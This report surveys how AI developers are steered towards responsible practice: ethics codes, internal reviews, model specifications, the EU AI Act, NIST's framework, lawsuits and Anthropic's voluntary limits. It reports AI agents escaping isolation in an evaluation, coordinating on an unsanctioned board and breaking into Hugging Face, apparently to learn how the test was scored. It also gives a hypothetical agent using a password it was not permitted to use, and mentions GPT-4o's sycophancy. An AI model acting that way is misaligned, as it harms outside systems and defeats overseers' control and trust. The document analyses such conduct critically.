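That is sensible for a single paper, since a paragraph about deepfakes in every article on training methods wouldn't be useful. But better reasoning will affect everything people do with language models, and authors can truthfully disclaim any direct effect in each paper that contributes to it. We can't tell from one checklist how often authors answer this way. Still, we should expect the NeurIPS requirement to change less than the Stanford review does, because it comes later in the research and no panel discusses the answers with every author.

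### Does a code of ethics change decisions?

A written code of ethics is probably the most common method, and one of the few that researchers have tested in a randomised experiment. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code published by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

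Participants imagined they had just joined a company as its lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company was built on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was built on the ACM code and showed them a short version of the code. Everyone then decided what to do in 11 situations based on real dilemmas, such as how much data to collect from users.

The ACM code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled a dispute in which an engineer took self-driving car software home from Waymo. Participants could download data to a personal hard drive and keep working at home, or stay late at the office. Among professionals, 84% chose to stay late, both in the group that had seen the code (41 of 49) and in the group that had not (47 of 56). Even students whose web activity suggested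 that they had looked at the material answered no differently from the others.

The experiment does not prove that codes are useless. With groups of 49 and 56, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 19 percentage points on an evenly divided question, so the study would have missed a small effect. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, which may have been enough to influence them. A code can have other uses, such as giving an employee grounds to refuse an order. In other professions, several experiments have found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect. But a company that publishes a code and does nothing else has little reason to expect its developers to behave differently.

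McNamara and colleagues found a hint that real cases might work better. Another of their situations resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly when it detected an emissions test. None of the 19 students who recognised the story would have built the cheating software, while students who did not mention it were significantly more willing to. The researchers did not choose at random who knew the story, so those students may have been better informed or more interested in ethics. Still, a real case shows what happened to the people involved, which a principle does not. Farsight includes news articles for the same reason, though the prototype's testers found suggested uses more helpful than news of past incidents.

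### Giving reviewers time and authority

A better form won't help when a method fails because the team had no time or the reviewer had no power, so Deng and colleagues recommend changing the organisation. They want companies to build ethical checks into existing product reviews and launch decisions, name the people responsible for the outcome, and give staff a clear way to raise concerns with someone senior.

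One reason to review early is that changes take less time. Suppose that one concern in five is justified, and that a team has to act on all five to fix the real problem. If each change takes two days at the design stage, the team spends 10 days for each real problem. If each takes 40 days once the model is trained, it spends 200. So concerns that are worth acting on early can seem like a nuisance late in the project, even if the reviewer is right just as often. This fits what ethics workers told Ali and colleagues, who heard that teams welcomed them at the idea stage and ignored them before launch.

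Early review will not catch faults that appear only in the finished model, as sycophancy did in GPT-4o. Someone needs the authority to stop a launch when such faults appear. Hadley and others proposed in 2024 that companies set up algorithm review boards, modelled on the committees that approve research on human subjects. Deng and colleagues say such boards are rare and often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process.

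Managers can fairly object that reviewers with a veto will block too much if they are blamed for every harmful launch but get no credit for useful ones. A company could instead let reviewers delay a launch for a fixed period if they give written reasons. A senior executive would then have to either fix the problem or sign a statement accepting the risk. This would keep the decision with someone responsible for the whole product and make warnings hard to overlook.

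Performance targets for responsible AI would give staff a reason to cooperate before anyone has to stop a launch. Some companies already count good documentation towards employees' targets, and Deng and colleagues report that this has kept people working on it despite the labour involved. Staff will work towards whatever the company counts, so a target for completed impact assessments will produce assessments, and a target of no unresolved ethical problems will reward teams for not looking for them. A better target would be the number of serious problems that a team failed to find or record, counted by an outsider who checks a sample of launches. A team can improve that number only by looking harder and being honest about what it finds.

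These proposals are plausible and address the obstacles that practitioners describe, but almost all the evidence for them comes from interviews. Nobody has compared similar teams with and without a veto. The Stanford review is the closest thing to a test, since it happened early and controlled access to something people wanted. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could attach a similar condition to permission to hire staff or interns.

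### The business case and its limits

Practitioners often persuade companies to pay for ethics work by arguing that it is profitable, because responsible products keep customers' trust, protect the brand and reduce the risk of lawsuits and fines. Zimmer and others argued in 2022 that the long-term financial value of responsible AI should be a core part of company strategy. Customer demand can make the financial argument more immediate. Two studies in Deng and colleagues' review found that work on explaining models' decisions gained support once customers asked for it.

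The usual objection to the business case for ethics is that it fails whenever ethics does not pay. Suppose a lender could spend $200,000 on a safeguard that would prevent $1 million of harm to people its model wrongly refuses. If those people can complain, sue or go elsewhere, the safeguard might save the lender $300,000, and the lender will adopt it. If they never learn that the model made a mistake, the safeguard might save only $50,000, and the lender will turn it down, even though the harm is the same. Relying on the business case therefore works best for people who already have some power over the company.

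There is evidence that companies apply ethics selectively. Deng et al. cite research by Metcalf et al. and Mittal et al. in which organisations adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations and did little about the underlying harms. Hadley et al. describe companies that followed ethical practices only where these suited their business. Practitioners in many of the studies said that justifying ethics by its profitability tended to produce superficial compliance.

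A fairness team that justified its budget by promising savings is also in a weak position if the savings don't appear, because its manager can use the same reasoning to argue that the company should close it.

The business case is still worth making where it is true. An engineer who gets a safeguard approved by pointing to customer complaints has still protected the customers. But making profit the only argument is a mistake, because it leaves the company with no reason to act in the cases that most need an ethical argument. Binding rules can change that by making it expensive to harm powerless people.

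### Writing values down for the model itself

The methods above are meant to influence developers. A newer approach is to write a document describing how the model should behave, then train and test the model against it.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the spec, a model should normally treat a person's instructions as the best guide to what that person values, within limits that OpenAI sets and under human oversight. OpenAI also dropped many detailed style rules, reasoning that a more capable model needs judgement for situations that no instruction covers.

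Microsoft published a draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task if it can succeed only by getting around the rules.

A ranking like this affects how performance should be measured. Suppose two AI agents each attempt 100 office tasks. Agent X completes 92, but in six of them it uses a password it had no permission to use. Agent Y completes 86 and stops in the same six cases to ask for permission. X has the higher completion rate, but under Microsoft's draft, both agents completed the same 86 tasks properly and X broke the rules six times. A team that adopts the code but still picks agents by completion rate will choose X, even though it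 violates the code.

The approaches in the two documents also carry different risks. Firm rules are easier to test and give some protection against a model that is confident and wrong. But rules can suit unexpected situations badly, and human control depends on how good the person in charge is. Judgement handles unexpected situations better, but it is harder for outsiders to check, because a developer can describe almost any behaviour as the model's best judgement. Partly for this reason, OpenAI keeps some firm boundaries. It is also exploring ways to train models to understand why the principles matter.

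It is too early to know how well either document works. Microsoft has not yet used its draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, while OpenAI's new version is only weeks old. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, which suggests that written values alone may not be enough.

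## Do laws, lawsuits and voluntary limits change what developers measure?

In April 2025, OpenAI could decide for itself whether to test an update for sycophancy before launch. Outside pressure has since grown. The European Union has begun to enforce rules on how developers test their most advanced models, and several American states have sued OpenAI. Anthropic has dropped one voluntary limit and adopted others.

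### What does the EU AI Act require?

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its most detailed requirements apply to *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job candidates or scores loan applicants. Three of its articles deal directly with metrics.

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online text, requires the supplier of such a system to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them as far as technically feasible. Before selling the system, the supplier must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Requiring metrics to be defined in advance is valuable because it stops a team from choosing its fairness metric after seeing the results.

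But the article doesn't specify a metric or a threshold. One supplier of hiring software could decide to accept wrongly rejecting 5% of the qualified applicants in any group, another could decide on 15%, and both would have defined a threshold beforehand. The remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't specify who judges it. In practice the supplier makes the value judgement first, and a regulator may later dispute it. The article also covers only risks that better design or better information could reasonably reduce, so it excludes a serious risk that nothing can reduce, even though such a risk may be the best reason not to launch.

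*Article 10*, on data, requires suppliers to state their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". Under this rule, the makers of the hospital tool would have had to write down that they were treating spending as a measure of need. Somebody might still have approved the tool, but a doctor reading the document could have objected to that specific statement. Suppliers must also look for biases and gaps in their data, and use data that represent the people and places the system is meant for.

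Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and makes suppliers declare that level, and the metric they used, in the instructions. Buyers will then know the metric, but they will still have to work out whether it weights errors as they would.

Testing for bias often requires data on ethnicity or health, which European privacy law tightly restricts. The AI Act already let suppliers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the Act to extend this permission, where strictly necessary, to developers of other AI systems and to organisations that use them. This removes one legal obstacle to measuring how well a system performs for different groups of people.

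The same amendments postponed most of the duties described so far. They took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The main dates are now as follows.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
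| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. That is a fair reason, since a company can hardly show that it meets a standard that hasn't been written. But apart from systems for public authorities, a high-risk system already on the market on the starting date is exempt until its design changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years, while an identical one launched in January 2028 would have to comply. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid large changes, perhaps including some that would make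 the tool fairer.

The new ban on sexual images shows how a prohibition can also require measurement. A supplier breaks it by selling a system that is intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and lacks adequate safeguards. The amendments describe adequate safeguards as ones that demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. To demonstrate that, a developer has to measure how often people get past its filters. The lawmakers also clarified that the ban on child abuse material need not stop legitimate testing for compliance.

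### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

A *general-purpose* model, such as the ones behind chatbots, can do many tasks, so its developer cannot test every use. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains that the Act requires developers of these models to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The most advanced models carry *systemic risk*, meaning they could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. Their developers must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents.

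For these models, *Article 55*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that developers should do the necessary evaluations before a model's first release, using either their own staff or independent testers. A company can therefore still evaluate its own models in many cases.

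The voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta still has to obey the Act itself.

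For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models, although its AI Office discussed compliance with developers. Since August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

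For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. If its managers put the chance of such a fine at 5%, the expected cost is €30 million. On financial grounds alone, they would pay €20 million for an evaluation that removed this risk, but not €50 million. Their decision therefore depends as much on the likelihood of enforcement as on the size of the fine.

The AI Office's power to demand documents may matter sooner than the fines, because developers leave much out of what they publish voluntarily. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power.

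In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, and its questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty may be that much of the Act concerns products on the market, while an agent can do damage during a company's own tests.

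### A voluntary framework that covers more

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. *Govern* assigns responsibility, *map* identifies who could be affected and how, *measure* assesses the risks, and *manage* deals with them. NIST is now revising the framework.

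The framework goes further in some ways than the three articles on high-risk systems. It calls for organisations to document construct validation, consider the non-financial harm errors cause, and assess the environmental impact of training. It also recommends regular assessment by people who did not build the system, and checks on whether the metrics work.

Its most unusual recommendation is that organisations document risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured". Suppose a company plans to launch a companion chatbot but has no good test for emotional dependence. If its report leaves out dependence, readers cannot tell whether the company tested for it and found nothing or never tested at all. If the company instead writes "we did not measure dependence, because we have no reliable test", a manager has to decide whether to launch without knowing the risk. Even without a test, the company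 could interview users or limit how long children can use the product.

The drawback of NIST's framework is that organisations can pick whichever parts they like. NIST asks that a system's remaining risk not exceed the organisation's "risk tolerance", but the organisation sets that tolerance itself, so a company willing to expose its users to a great deal of risk could still follow the framework faithfully.

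### What effect has regulation had?

The evidence comes mostly from practitioners' accounts. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners have a powerful argument for money and staff when they tell their leaders that responsible AI work is a condition of selling in a regulated market. The argument works especially well in companies that already have a legal department. Companies also prepare for rules not yet in force by writing policies and creating jobs. The EU's postponement may therefore set back fairness work even before the new dates arrive, because a company that expected to need a fairness team in 2026 can now put off hiring one.

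Law has most clearly shaped developers' concern about privacy. Privacy ranks first in surveys of practitioners' priorities, which Deng and colleagues attribute to existing privacy laws. Developers in the studies from 2019 to 2022 already raised it as their main concern, because of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a similar law in California. European practitioners were also consistently more aware of responsible AI, and often mentioned EU rules when explaining why.

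Culture may explain part of this difference. According to one study, Germany's tradition of works councils, which give employees a say in how companies run, has helped establish ethical practices. Awareness does not always depend on binding rules, either. Australian practitioners said their government's voluntary AI ethics principles had influenced them.

A law that makes companies measure one thing can make another harder to measure. Developers in health care told researchers that privacy rules made it difficult to share data with the clinicians who could have spotted problems. Companies that wanted to test products with marginalised groups struggled to find participants, partly because of limits on collecting demographic data. Those limits protect people from misuse of their data, but they can make discrimination harder to detect. The EU's wider permission to use sensitive data for finding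 bias is an attempt to deal with this conflict.

Legal duties can also lead to what Deng and colleagues call *symbolic compliance*, which means adopting procedures that satisfy a regulator without changing what the company does. In finance, human resources and health care, where anti-discrimination or privacy laws already applied, some organisations formally required fairness testing but rarely gave anyone the expertise or support to do it. Deng and colleagues cite Edelman's research on American employers, who responded to anti-discrimination law by creating personnel procedures. Courts came to accept such procedures as evidence of good faith, even where the underlying practices had not changed.

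Suppliers could easily comply with Articles 9 and 10 only symbolically, by filling many pages with risks and assumptions and still selling the same product. Deng and colleagues want regulators to ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about each risk they found. For example, a regulator could ask the supplier of a hiring tool which designs it rejected because of test results. If the answer is always "none", the tests may not be influencing anything.

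Testing is also harder when responsibility is divided among several companies. A bank that wants to check its chatbot for bias may depend on a software firm that holds the users' data, and that firm may depend on a model whose developer reveals little about its design. Each company could truthfully say that it lacks the information for a proper test.

All the studies in the review appeared before September 2025, so they cannot show how enforcement of the AI Act has affected developers. They give good reason to think that regulation increases budgets and awareness, but much less evidence that it reduces harm.

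### Can lawsuits make companies look for harm?

Regulators try to prevent harm before a product reaches the public, while courts usually act afterwards. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

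California sued OpenAI on 16 November over a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot".

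METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. The test was meant to measure a danger but caused real damage, so developers need safeguards for their tests as well as their products.

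A court may reject the states' claims, but even an unproven claim can affect what a company measures. A company that advertises a chatbot as safe for children needs evidence about children, and a good average over all its users won't provide it. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal documents, which may show outsiders which tests a company ran, which it skipped and what its staff warned about.

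The same process may discourage testing. Suppose a company finds that 3 conversations in 10,000 go dangerously wrong, and launches anyway. Lawyers for an injured user could use that result to show that the company knew of the danger. A cynical manager might decide that skipping the test would have been legally safer. Courts can weaken this incentive by asking what a careful company would have foreseen, as well as what this one knew. The word "foreseeable" matters in California's case because it could allow the state to win even if OpenAI never measured the risk.

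### How far can a company limit itself?

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors were doing. A bad enough measurement was therefore supposed to stop development. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

The argument for dropping voluntary limits is that a pause by one company may achieve little, because its customers will leave and its rivals will build the dangerous model anyway, perhaps with fewer precautions. But everyone knew there would be competition when Anthropic made its promise, and a commitment that a company drops when keeping it hurts its business offers little protection in the situation it was made for.

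On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do.

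Twelve days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced new limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The company had delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable, while smaller-scale research continues.

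The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of six weeks. Such a small effect makes sense if other developers keep working and Anthropic continues its own smaller projects.

However, the estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Amodei gave a different purpose for the delay, and six weeks could be enough to fix a security weakness that would have let someone steal the model. To judge whether the delay served its purpose, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic improved and how it tested the improvement. Similarly, the effect of the pause on releases depends on how good the filters must be and who decides that they are good enough.

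### Which harms can each route reach?

A duty to test before launch is most useful for harms that victims cannot see. The patients whom the hospital tool passed over could not compare their scores with those of equally sick people, so they were unlikely to sue. A regulator who asked for results by race and illness could have found the problem without a complaint. A voluntary framework could have led the makers to run the same test, but would not have required it.

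Lawsuits can address harms that no rule or benchmark anticipated, because an injured person can argue that a careful company would have prevented them. Lawsuits work best for severe harms that someone can trace to a product. If a lending model wrongly costs each of 100,000 people $50, few will have a reason to hire a lawyer, even though the total loss is $5 million.

Voluntary limits can apply before a model has users, has harmed anyone or even has a finished design. The AI Act partly covers this period, since the European Commission says developers must notify it once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But only the company can decide at short notice to postpone training because its engineers are worried. It can also reverse that decision just as quickly, and it cannot make its competitors wait.
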